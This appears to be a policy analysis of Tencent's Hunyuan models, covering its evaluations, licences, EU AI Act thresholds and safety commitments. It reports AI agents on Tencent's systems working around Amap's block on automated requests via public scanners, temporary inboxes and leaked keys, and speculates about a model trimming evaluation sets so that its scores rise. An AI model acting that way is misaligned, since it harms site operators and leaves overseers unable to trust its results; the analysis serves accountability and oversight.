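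Neither published figure supports the word "recursive". In a recursive process, each improvement helps produce the next, so it matters whether the gains continue. If every round made training 20 per cent faster, five rounds would make it about 2.5 times as fast. If the gain halved each time, five rounds would make it only about 1.4 times as fast, and further rounds would add almost nothing. The two figures cannot distinguish these cases because they come from different systems, one for running a model and one for training smaller ones.

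Tencent may already have better evidence. In its launch blog, it listed "model iteration" among the areas where it had built difficult internal tests and Hy4 was still well behind the best closed models. A test of how well a model can improve other models is close to what a frontier-risk evaluator would want. Tencent did not publish the score, and doing so for Hy4 preview, Hy4 and each later model would show whether the ability is growing quickly.

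Of the four areas that Hy4 preview worked on, evaluation frameworks deserve the most scrutiny. For example, the model might propose removing test questions on which graders often disagree. If they disagree because some of them fall for the model's persuasive wrong answers, removing those questions hides a real fault. This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions, since a proposal that raises scores is likely to look like progress.

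The usual remedy is for people to keep a separate set of tests that the model cannot see or change, and to review every change to the other tests. Tencent's announcement mentions neither practice. It would be particularly useful to know whether the tests in Hy4's safety evaluation card relied on any framework that Hy4 preview had helped to optimise.

### The agents that went after Amap

In October 2026, AI agents on Tencent's systems showed roughly the behavior that a test for acting beyond instructions is designed to detect, but on the open internet.

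A group of researchers called the Swarmchasers found many agents working in parallel on the same kind of task (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026, *We found a Chinese agent fleet*). Each agent used data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, to try to find out what share of visitors to a park, museum, zoo or hospital navigated to each entrance. On 4 October, the busiest day in this preliminary report, the agents generated 1,810 scans covering 213 places.

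Amap blocks routine automated requests. To get around the block, the agents submitted Amap pages to urlquery.net, a public scanner that opens web pages and reports what it finds, and used webhook.site, which provides temporary inboxes for web traffic, to receive the results. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reports that they also used Amap keys and security codes found in publicly available code. 凤凰网科技 adds that some agents probed parts of Amap's systems not yet in public use.

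The Swarmchasers' later report, published on 14 October, counted 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Most failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences. A few got data through cached pages and intermediary services. For example, Perez and colleagues found a result for Beijing's World Park showing that 41 per cent of users navigated to the East Gate.

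An AI agent that treats a block as something to get around, and uses other people's keys to do it, could cause serious harm on a task with higher stakes, even though information about which gate is popular is unlikely to hurt anyone.

#### Tencent's statement

Tencent responded on 16 October in a post from its Hunyuan account on X. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) takes its title from the company's wording. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that none of its Hunyuan models was behind the requests. After a review, the company reported no sign that the agents had worked together or that anyone had deliberately targeted Amap. It promised tighter limits on agents' internet access and closer monitoring.

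The outside evidence fits two of these points well. Perez and colleagues also found no sign that the agents were communicating, so they called them a fleet rather than a swarm. The agents did run on Tencent's systems. Tencent Cloud servers had created 14 of the 15 inboxes for the Amap work that the researchers could read, and the agents' traffic passed through a proxy called "hysandbox-ats".

It is less clear which models were involved. In their preliminary report, Perez and colleagues judged that the fleet was "likely from Tencent Hy" and that its code matched both Hy4, then public only as a preview, and Zhipu's GLM models. This could still be consistent with Tencent's denial, since agents built on GLM, a third-party model, would fit the company's account. The proxy's name suggests that the sandbox belonged to the Hy team, but the team could run any company's model in it.

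The agents' own labels do not reliably show which model they ran on. They used the label "claude" in 211 scans, although the researchers concluded that the fleet was almost certainly not running on Anthropic's model. 凤凰网科技 reports that the researchers considered the agents' claims about their identity unreliable. A false name could be a disguise or a habit the model had picked up from its training text, and outsiders cannot tell which without the logs. Tencent's denial is plausible, but no one else can confirm it unless the company names the models and publishes some of those logs.

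#### How much control Tencent had

At 03:33 UTC on 5 October, someone left a note citing the preliminary report in one of the fleet's inboxes. The tagged scans stopped 38 minutes later but resumed at noon. When an inbox reached its limit of 50 requests, the agents created new ones. The activity continued until at least 8 October.

The pause may have been a coincidence. If it was, Tencent's staff probably did not notice the public report about their agents for several days. If someone at Tencent paused the agents and then restarted them, that person presumably did not think the behaviour was a problem. A third possibility is that Tencent tried to stop the agents and failed, which would be loss of control in the full sense, but no published evidence points to that.

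Amir also reports that researchers hid a message for the fleet and that the agents replied. If so, text from strangers was reaching the models while they worked, and an attacker could have tried to give them new instructions.

That Tencent was running the test matters more for judging its safety practice than which models were involved. The sandbox in its 2025 reports had no access to outside networks, whereas these agents could reach the internet through a proxy. Many useful tests of agents need web access, but the operator can restrict it to approved sites and have someone watch for unusual traffic. Tencent has promised changes along these lines. It has not said what the new controls are, when it discovered the problem or what instructions the agents had. The instructions matter because an agent that ignores a website's restrictions after being told to respect them is more worrying than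 one told only to find an answer.

The Straits Times calls the episode less serious than incidents disclosed by American developers, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip about a homicide. It also says Tencent's statement was apparently the first in which a major Chinese company acknowledged an incident of this type. Tencent deserves some credit for responding publicly within two days of the fuller report.

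Tencent could also turn the incident into a test for Hy4, which it launched 19 days after the statement. It could build a mock map service that blocks automated requests, ask Hy4 for the busiest zoo entrance and tell it not to work around any block. The share of runs in which Hy4 worked around the block anyway would directly measure one form of overstepping. Tencent could publish the result without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

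### Who has tested Hunyuan from outside

No outside group appears to have published a frontier-risk result for a Hunyuan model. Artificial Analysis tested Hy4 for general ability and factual reliability, not frontier risk. The Swarmchasers observed agents whose models they could not identify with certainty.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the most likely place to find such a result. Its first report covered models from 15 developers, and a Hunyuan model may have been among them, but no Hunyuan score has been found. Any score in that report would be for a model from 2025 or earlier. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. That was two weeks after the release of Hy3 and almost six weeks before Hy4 preview, so version 2.0 could not have included Hy4 at launch. Concordia may have added it since.

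The gap matters more after the update, in which Concordia found that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If models can change that much between editions, a good result for a 2025 Hunyuan model would do little to reassure someone about to run Hy4.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed warning levels for severe risks, including loss of control, but neither it nor Britain's AISI appears to have published a result for a Hunyuan model. There also seems to be no academic study testing whether a Hunyuan model can copy itself to another machine without help. The seven-system safety report that included Alibaba and ByteDance did not include Tencent.

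The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. No company scored above a C- on existential safety, the index's category for the most extreme risks. Even a good grade for Tencent would not show how a particular model behaves, and the index came out in July, before either version of Hy4.

One plausible reason for the lack of outside tests is that evaluators have limited time and start with the strongest models. Hy4 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the second-best result for a Chinese laboratory but well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. Outside evaluators tested Kimi's safeguards soon after its release.

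Cost is a much less convincing explanation. At the preview's prices, which Tencent kept for Hy4, 1,000 questions with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each would cost about $5. Tests of agents are more expensive, but Artificial Analysis spent about $0.78 per task on Hy4, so 1,000 tasks of similar length would cost around $780. The main expense would be staff time to design the tasks and read the logs.

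Tencent published Hy4's base model alongside the finished one, 凤凰网科技 reports, so outside researchers can give both the same task, which they cannot do with most closed models. If the finished model falsely claims success more often than the base model, the later training is a likely cause. The base model follows instructions poorly, so researchers would first need to show it a few worked examples.

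## Reading the licences as a safety measure

Outsiders need the right to run a Hunyuan model before they can test it. Until July 2026, many lacked that right because Tencent's community licence, which covered most of the downloadable models, excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Britain's AISI, for example, would have needed separate permission from Tencent, or another legal basis, to test one of those models on a cyber range.

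Tencent's licences permitted people to copy and use its models under conditions that included a list of forbidden uses. Apart from a model's trained refusals, these conditions were the main safeguard that came with a downloaded copy.

### The main terms of the community licence

Tencent adapted the licence for different kinds of model. It published one version in January 2025 with Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects (Tencent, 2025). The version it published that September with the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 has nearly the same wording (Tencent, 2025). The language models had their own licences, whose terms may differ in detail. The image licence defines "Tencent Hunyuan" broadly enough to include large language models, which suggests that Tencent worked from a common template.

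The territorial clause, the bluntest in the licences, grants no rights in the three excluded places and extends the ban to whatever the model produces. A studio in Tokyo could design a character with the image model but could not show the picture at a trade fair in Paris. As a safety measure, the clause mostly keeps out companies, universities and government testers, because they will respect it. A copyright clause is unlikely to deter someone in Paris who is planning a serious crime.

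Companies needed separate permission to use the image model if they had more than 100 million monthly users, or the 3D model if they had more than one million. Tencent could refuse for any reason. The limits applied to user numbers in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that grew past the limit a year later did not have to ask. Companies applying to use the 3D model had to tell Tencent their line of business and what they wanted the model for. Neither licence gave Tencent any other way to learn a user's plans in advance, and the permission requirement covered only companies with a large existing audience, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose from a scandal.

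Tencent also prohibited using a model or its output to improve any other AI model, except one derived from Hunyuan. This protects Tencent commercially, since a rival could otherwise train a cheaper model on Hunyuan's answers, but it could also hinder safety work. If a university laboratory collected harmful answers from a Hunyuan model and trained a filter to recognise them, it would seem to be in breach, because the filter is another AI model.

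Anyone who passed a model on had to include a copy of the licence, mark the files they had changed and write Tencent's use restrictions into their own contracts as an enforceable term. This design is sensible because it can bind a company that has never dealt with Tencent. However, it works only while everyone complies, because if one person uploads a copy without the licence, the people who download it may never learn about the restrictions.

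Tencent could end the licence if a user broke any of the terms, and the user then had to delete the model. Tencent did not have to end it, even if the user had written malware. The licence ended automatically only if a user sued someone, claiming that the model or its output infringed the user's own intellectual property.

Tencent supplied the models "as is" and made users solely responsible for deciding whether a model suited their purpose. Users also had to protect Tencent against third-party claims over their use of a model. Such terms are common for free downloadable software, but anyone adopting one of these models would have had to judge its risks without a published safety score.

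### Exhibit A and severe harm

Tencent lists the forbidden uses in an appendix, Exhibit A, titled "Acceptable Use Policy". The versions for the image and 3D models contain the same 20 items. Both are dated 5 November 2024, and Tencent released Hunyuan-Large that month. The language models may well have started with the same list, but only the licence in a model's download folder can confirm that.

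Many of the items concern everyday abuse, such as fake reviews, defamation and impersonation. Eight have a bearing on severe harm.

| Item | Forbidden use | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Breaking any applicable law | Hacking and weapons work, wherever they are illegal |
| 3 and 4 | Harming oneself or others, with the model or its output | Almost any attack on people |
| 5 | Overriding or circumventing Tencent's safeguards | Jailbreaks, and retraining that removes refusals |
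| 10 | Generating or spreading malware or other content meant to harm electronic systems | Most cyberattack tools |
| 14 | High-stakes automated decisions, including the management of critical infrastructure | Letting a model run part of a power grid |
| 16 | Carrying out, planning or encouraging violent extremism or terrorism | A terrorist attack with any weapon |
| 19 | Military purposes | Weapons development for armed forces |

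Tencent's list does not mention weapons of any kind, including biological and chemical ones. This makes little legal difference, because someone who used a model to make a nerve agent would break several other rules. The omission is still surprising, since the list covers lesser harms such as fake reviews. Of the dangers in TC260's 2024 passage on severe risks, the list includes only malware.

Exhibit A also does little to prevent deception or loss of control, because every item is a promise about what the user will do. When an AI agent works around a website's block on its own initiative, as the agents on Tencent's systems did in October 2026, its user may have asked for nothing improper. Item 14 comes closest to addressing this, since it keeps a model away from decisions where an unnoticed mistake would do the most damage.

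Item 5 creates a problem for testers because Exhibit A has no exception for research. A laboratory that retrained a model to stop refusing, in order to measure the model's capabilities, would break the licence. Item 10 is less of an obstacle, because a tester who has a model write attack code in a sandbox can argue that the code is not meant to harm anything. Tencent could have solved both problems with one sentence allowing safety research.

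Tencent reserved the right to update the list, but the September 2025 licence still carried the 2024 date, even though Tencent had released much more capable models by then. The company does revise its licences. Tencent's *Update LICENSE.txt* added a clause to the non-commercial licence of an earlier 3D model, requiring businesses to tell customers who really provides a service built on it. A court would have to decide whether such a change binds someone who accepted the earlier text.

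### What a licence can do, and what it can't

A licence works best on companies, which have an address, customers and usually a lawyer who reads the terms before anyone installs the model. A ban on military use can end a project at that stage, without Tencent hearing of it. If Tencent discovers a breach, it can demand that the company stop, ask a hosting site to take down a copy, or sue. The image and 3D licences send disputes to Hong Kong courts, so Tencent might then have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

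But Tencent first has to find out about the breach, and a downloaded model sends it no usage data. Use of online services can be measured. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿，flash上线首日已破50万亿* (2026) reports that use of the Hy4 models passed 100 trillion tokens in a day for the first time. OpenCode, a platform for developers, counted 164,800 people who tried Hy4 flash there in two weeks. Nobody has comparable figures for copies on private machines. The smallest version of Hy4 flash is about 30 per cent of the original size and runs on consumer hardware.

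Tencent also does not know who most of its licensees are. Under the image and 3D licences, people accept the terms by using the model, without giving a name. At one point, the download page for Tencent's *Hy3-preview* showed 60,712 downloads in the previous month. If one download in 10,000 were by someone planning a serious attack, that would be about six downloads, and Tencent could not identify them. Someone planning a biological attack already risks a long prison sentence, so the threat of a civil claim from Tencent adds almost no deterrence.

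The duty to delete a model after termination likewise depends on the user's honesty. Tencent distributes Hy4 through four sites, according to 凤凰网科技, and others republish the models. AMAImedia, for example, hosts a compressed copy of the Hy4 preview. The current licence allows this, but even under the old one Tencent would have had to find each copy before it could object.

The community licence was therefore a reasonable safeguard against firms automating their hiring decisions, but a very weak one against terrorists.

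### The change to Apache 2.0 in 2026

Tencent released Hy3 preview in April 2026 under the "Tencent Hy Community License Agreement". The finished model, *Hy3*, followed 74 days later, and its model card gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Hy4 preview and Hy4 have the same licence.

| | Community licence (image and 3D versions) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the EU, UK and South Korea | Forbidden | Allowed |
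| Companies above the user limit | Need Tencent's permission | No limit |
| Improving other AI models | Forbidden, except models derived from Hunyuan | Allowed |
| List of forbidden uses | 20 items | None |
| Duties when passing the model on | Include the licence, mark changes, impose the use restrictions | Include the licence, mark changes, keep existing notices |
| Ending the licence | Tencent may end it after any breach | No general right to withdraw it from users who comply |
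| Warranty | None | None |

Tencent called the new licence "commercially friendly" and said it would let developers worldwide download and use Hy3. On Hy3's discussion page, one person in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and removing "the EU license blocks". Another user pointed to the licence of HY-MT1.5-7B, a different Tencent model, as an example of the old ban.

There is also a good safety argument for the change. A British or European laboratory can now run Hy4, retrain it, remove its refusals and publish what it finds without breaking the licence. It can also use harmful answers from the model to train a filter. Small research groups benefit because they already know the licence and don't have to pay a lawyer to interpret it.

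In exchange, Tencent gave up its contractual ban on military use, malware and the other uses listed in Exhibit A. Most of the worst uses are still crimes, so the change probably removes little protection against severe harm. It removes more where the law is weaker than the licence was. For example, a company in a country with few rules on AI may now be free to let Hy4 decide who gets a loan.

The timing is harder to defend, because Tencent dropped the use policy with Hy3 in July but did not announce limits on Hy4's cybersecurity training data until November. Hy3 and Hy4 preview therefore came out with no use policy and no announced replacement. If the company considered Exhibit A a real safeguard, it should have replaced it in July. Otherwise, the licence should not have counted as much of a safeguard in the earlier releases either.

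As a middle option, Tencent could have kept a short ban on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, with an exception for research, and dropped the territorial limit. Such a licence would have been less convenient than Apache 2.0 and no better at stopping an anonymous attacker, but Tencent would have kept a legal claim against companies that broke its terms.

An old licence can achieve little once a better model is available without it. For example, anyone who dislikes the terms of Hy3 preview can download the finished Hy3 instead, which has the same number of parameters and fewer conditions.

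### The EU's threshold for systemic risk

Tencent does not appear to have explained why it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. While the licence barred all use in the EU, Tencent could argue that it was not offering the model there. It cannot easily argue this for Hy3 or Hy4, which it offers to developers worldwide without the exclusion.

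The Act sorts models partly by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train them. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could have serious effects across the EU market. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

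The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission counts loss of control as a systemic risk, so if Hy4 is in this class, its evaluation would have to go beyond the cyberattack and biology tests that Tencent described at the launch.

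Publishing the weights does not remove this duty. The Act exempts some open models from certain paperwork, but PPC Land reports that to qualify, a model's licence must allow use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions. Apache 2.0 meets that condition, while the image and 3D licences would have had trouble meeting it because of their user limits. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes, however, that models with systemic risk cannot use the exemptions.

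The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, and the providers' duties began on 2 August. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026. Later amendments may have changed these dates.

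### Whether Hy4 crosses the threshold

Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model (C) from its number of active parameters (N) and the number of tokens in its training text (D). The common rule is C = 6ND. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Models such as Hy4 use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those.

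*Hunyuan-Large* gives a more detailed formula, which allows for the extra work of handling long texts and of using only part of the model at a time:

C ≈ 9.59ND + 2.3 × 10⁸D

The team trained Hunyuan-Large, which has 52 billion active parameters, on 7 trillion tokens. The first term is 9.59 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.49 × 10²⁴, and the second adds about 1.6 × 10²¹. The total is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 35 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The simpler rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁴, which is also below the systemic-risk threshold.

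Hy4 has 49 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Hunyuan-Large, so whether it crosses the line depends almost entirely on how much text Tencent used. The simple rule puts the crossing at 10²⁵ / (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰), or about 34 trillion tokens, and the Hunyuan-Large formula puts it at about 21 trillion.

| Training tokens for Hy4 | Operations by 6ND | Operations by the Hunyuan-Large formula | Above 10²⁵? |
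|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | By neither |
| 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Only by the second |
| 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | By both |

The second formula may overstate the figure for Hy4. Tencent's researchers derived it for Hunyuan-Large's design, whereas Hy4 preview uses a newer method that needs less computation for long texts. The first formula leaves out some of the computation for long texts, so the true figure could well lie between the two.

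Tencent does not appear to have published a token count for Hy4. It said that it had significantly expanded the preview's data volume, but neither that statement nor the model card gives a figure. Thirty-four trillion tokens would be almost five times what Hunyuan-Large was trained on two years earlier, a large but not implausible increase.

The Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, so the total also includes later training and the production of artificial training text. Tencent describes the preview's later training as "substantially larger" than before. If the initial training used 28 trillion tokens, or about 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the simple rule, further computation equal to 22 per cent of that would take the model over the threshold. If Tencent built the finished Hy4 by continuing from the preview, the preview's training counts as well.

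Hy3 is much less likely to qualify. With 21 billion active parameters, it would need about 79 trillion tokens by the simple rule, or about 50 trillion by the Hunyuan-Large formula.

For the largest developers, 10²⁵ operations is no longer very much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed ten times that amount in February 2025. Chinese developers often have less computing power, so this estimate does not show where Hy4 falls. Still, a model close to the leading open ones could plausibly exceed 10²⁵ operations, so Tencent should publish the total. That number alone would be enough, and it would reveal little that a competitor could use.

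The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because smaller models can outperform larger ones, as Tencent's did in 2025. A developer that would run a test at a total of 11 × 10²⁴ should not skip it just because the total is 9 × 10²⁴.

The Act also does little about people who retrain Hy4 to remove its safeguards. CADE reports that someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. If Hy4 took 10²⁵ operations, a third would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as Hunyuan-Large's entire training. Retraining Hy4 on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 9 × 10¹⁹, roughly 38,000 times less than that. The duty to evaluate therefore stays with Tencent, the only party certain to have had the model before its release.

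### The EU code of practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few with the most advanced models. The Commission also says that signing reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty.

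Tencent does not appear to have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and TechInformed noted that the initial list included no Chinese companies. A later wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, but it does not mention Tencent. The Commission's own list of signatories would show any more recent change.

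A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. A company can also sign only part of the code, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. That chapter would suit Tencent well if Hy4 is over the threshold, because it would give the company an outside standard for its next safety evaluation card.

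## Holding Tencent to the December 2024 commitments

Tencent does not appear to have signed the EU code, but in December 2024 it voluntarily signed the Chinese AIIA commitments, so outsiders can judge it by a standard it accepted. Signatories promise, among other things, to red-team their models before release. Tencent's public record is strongest on infrastructure security and weakest on risk limits, and it looks much better for Hy4 than for earlier models. The commitments contain no rule for withholding a model, so a company could keep all of them and still publish the weights of a dangerous one.

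### Who issued the commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry group guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, drafted the commitments and released them through the alliance, according to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, as a CAICT announcement reposted by Secrss shows.

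The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. Tencent had released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, a month earlier, so the commitments apply to all its later releases but not to that one.

The signatories agreed to no deadlines or penalties. They did agree to be "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", so customers and researchers can reasonably ask Tencent for evidence that it is keeping the commitments.

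CAICT has more power than any customer to insist on an answer, because companies know that it advises their ministry. But it is not a detached judge, because it wrote the promises, collects the companies' accounts of how they keep them and runs its own safety tests. It also thanks Tencent, among other organisations, for helping with its 2026 report.

### The six promises and Tencent's record

| Promise | What would show that Tencent kept it | Public evidence |
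|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | A named person in charge, a written risk baseline, and safety measures for each open release | Partial for teams and measures, absent for the baseline |
| Model testing | Red-team results for every model, from before its release | Partial for TurboS and Hy4, absent for the others |
| Data protection | An outside audit of data controls, and an account of how Tencent finds tampered data | Partial for privacy, absent for tampering |
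| Infrastructure security | Tools in use, regular attack exercises, and a report after each incident | Strong for tools, partial for incidents |
| Transparency | Documents that give a model's risks as well as its skills and limits | Strong for skills, partial for limits, absent for severe risks before Hy4 |
| Safety research | Published studies of risks in new uses, especially AI agents | Partial for security, absent for agents that get out of control |

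On **safety teams**, CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety. It names the equivalent offices at Microsoft and IBM but not Tencent's, and it doesn't describe what Tencent's body can decide, most importantly whether it can stop a release over the product team's objections.

Signatories also promise to set "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that meet actual needs", which lets each company decide what those needs are. Nothing obliges a company to publish its baselines, and Tencent's model reports and cards before Hy4 contain none.

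The same promise requires "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. Tencent's limits on Hy4's cybersecurity training data are a good example of such a measure. Tencent announced nothing comparable for Hy3 or Hy4 preview, although it had signed the promise well over a year before either came out.

**Model testing** is the easiest promise to check. Since signing, Tencent has made eight releases: TurboS, A13B, the four small models, Hy3 preview, Hy3, Hy4 preview, Hy4 and Hy4 flash. It has reported red-teaming or dangerous-capability tests only for TurboS and Hy4. Tencent may have tested the others privately, and that would keep the promise because the testing clause itself does not require publication.

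The subject of the tests is a bigger weakness. Signatories agree to prioritize a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The clause doesn't refer to cyberattacks, biological weapons or deception. A company could therefore satisfy it by checking that a model gives safe medical advice and doesn't invent court rulings. With Hy4, Tencent went beyond what it had promised.

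**Data protection** covers users' information and training data. Signatories agree to encrypt the data they handle, control who can see it and look for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material for a model to learn from. Tencent's reports describe removing private details and filtering text for quality and toxicity. Such filters may catch some poisoned material, but they can miss false claims in polite, well-written text.

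In July 2026 Tencent was also one of the first 31 companies to sign a pact on personal information in AI agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The pact is another promise, and it doesn't show whether Tencent has kept its December 2024 commitments. An auditor's report would be much better evidence. As a large cloud company, Tencent may well have one for its data centres, though it might not cover poisoning.

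Tencent has done concrete work on **infrastructure security**. Its Zhuque Lab built AI-Infra-Guard, a tool that can recognise 30 kinds of AI software component and check them for known flaws. CAICT also credits Tencent with a monitoring service that uses inventories of an AI system's components, so that a company can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

These tools address a common problem. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. When people used it to run DeepSeek's models, it accepted connections without a login by default. A stranger who found such a machine could take information from it or feed it false data.

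The promise also covers what happens after something goes wrong, including who is responsible and what the company improves. Tencent had a chance to show this in October 2026, when its agents worked around the defences of Alibaba's map service. Tencent responded publicly and promised tighter controls, but it has not published who was responsible or what it changed.

**Transparency** means disclosing a model's functions, suitable uses, limitations and possible risks. Tencent's model cards contain many benchmark scores but little about limitations, and before Hy4 they contained no discussion of severe risks. Signatories may also inform the public through service agreements. On a lenient reading, the list of forbidden uses in the old community licence partly informed the public until Tencent dropped it, since readers could infer from a ban on malware that a model might write it.

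The **safety research** commitment is the only one whose wording comes close to covering loss of control. Signatories promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in new applications, such as agents and robots, and to share their findings. Tencent Xuanwu Lab does serious security research on finding software flaws, but that work concerns what a capable system can do for its operator. Research under this promise would examine when an agent stops following its operator. Tencent could make a good start by publishing its analysis of the October incident.

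### How the Seoul commitments differ

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) concludes from shared language that the Chinese commitments of December 2024 probably drew on the Seoul text.

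The Chinese text ties its testing to ordinary uses, so Singer is too generous in saying that both texts contain a promise of red-teaming to identify severe threats. The texts differ more on what a company must do after a bad result.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| When to assess a model | Testing before release or update, with risk management throughout | Before and during training, and at deployment |
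| Limit on risk | A baseline that each company sets | A threshold at which severe risk becomes intolerable |
| If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | No rule | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| Safety framework | No duty to publish one | Each company publishes one |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific clause |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises | Less detail |

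The Seoul signatories agreed "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases (MLex, 2025). They also have a duty to assess risks before and during training (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*).

A threshold specifies what a company will do if a model reaches a certain test result, while a baseline is a standard the model must meet. For example, a company might set a baseline that its chatbot must refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests, then retrain the model until it does. It might also set a threshold under which it will keep a model's weights private if novices who use the model can complete a stand-in for dangerous laboratory work.

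Suppose Tencent's specialists had found that Hy4 could break into well-defended networks, and that no change in training fixed this. The AIIA commitments would have required Tencent to manage the risk, take measures it considered appropriate and tell the public. It could then have published the weights with a warning. If it had signed the Seoul commitments and set a threshold below that level of skill, it would have had to withhold the model.

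Under the Seoul rule, each company chooses its own threshold and could set it so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. But the company has to publish the threshold, so others can criticise it before a release.

The Chinese text does have a clause on open-source releases, which is how most leading Chinese developers distribute their models, and its data and infrastructure promises address attacks that happen every day. Singer suggests that red lines may also have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them.

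#### Tencent and the Seoul list

Tencent had not signed the Seoul commitments as of February 2025. MLex reported that month that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. MLex described Tencent as an investor in MiniMax and Zhipu.

The four additions brought the total to 20, and CAICT still counted 20 in September 2025, so Tencent had not joined by then unless it replaced a company that left. There is no sign that it has joined since, though only the British government's current list could confirm whether it has.

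The two sets of promises are compatible, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai signed both. Singer says the organisers also approached Chinese companies before the summit, and does not think the companies' absence necessarily reflected a lack of interest.

Signing would not have guaranteed much by itself. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had fulfilled its promises by October 2025. Compliance elsewhere was patchy. Publishing a threshold, even without joining the list, would give Tencent more credibility than joining alone.

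### The disclosures of July 2025

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and it put them on a website that July. By then Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An Xin and ZTE had also signed, bringing the total to 22 companies. Eighteen of them took part, and the site presents 43 practices.

CAICT's summary of the material lists the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency procedures, all of which an outsider would want to see. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the entries as brief, fairly generic and lacking detailed insight into individual companies.

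If each practice came from one company, the 18 participants supplied an average of 2.4 practices each (43 / 18) to cover six promises. A company that documented only its two or three best practices would tell the public little about the rest.

CAICT's 2026 report does not name the 18 participants. Tencent was probably one, since about four in five signatories took part and the report uses Tencent's tools as examples. The entry on CAICT's website would confirm this. A useful entry would name the safety body, state the baseline and identify the models the red team tested. Even a detailed entry from July 2025 would predate Hy3 and Hy4, so Tencent would need to update it.

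In January 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed, CAICT proposed that the industry use controlled test environments and outside partners to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and that the measures they describe work in practice. It described this as future work.

### Two readings of the new framework

CAICT and several partners released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety.

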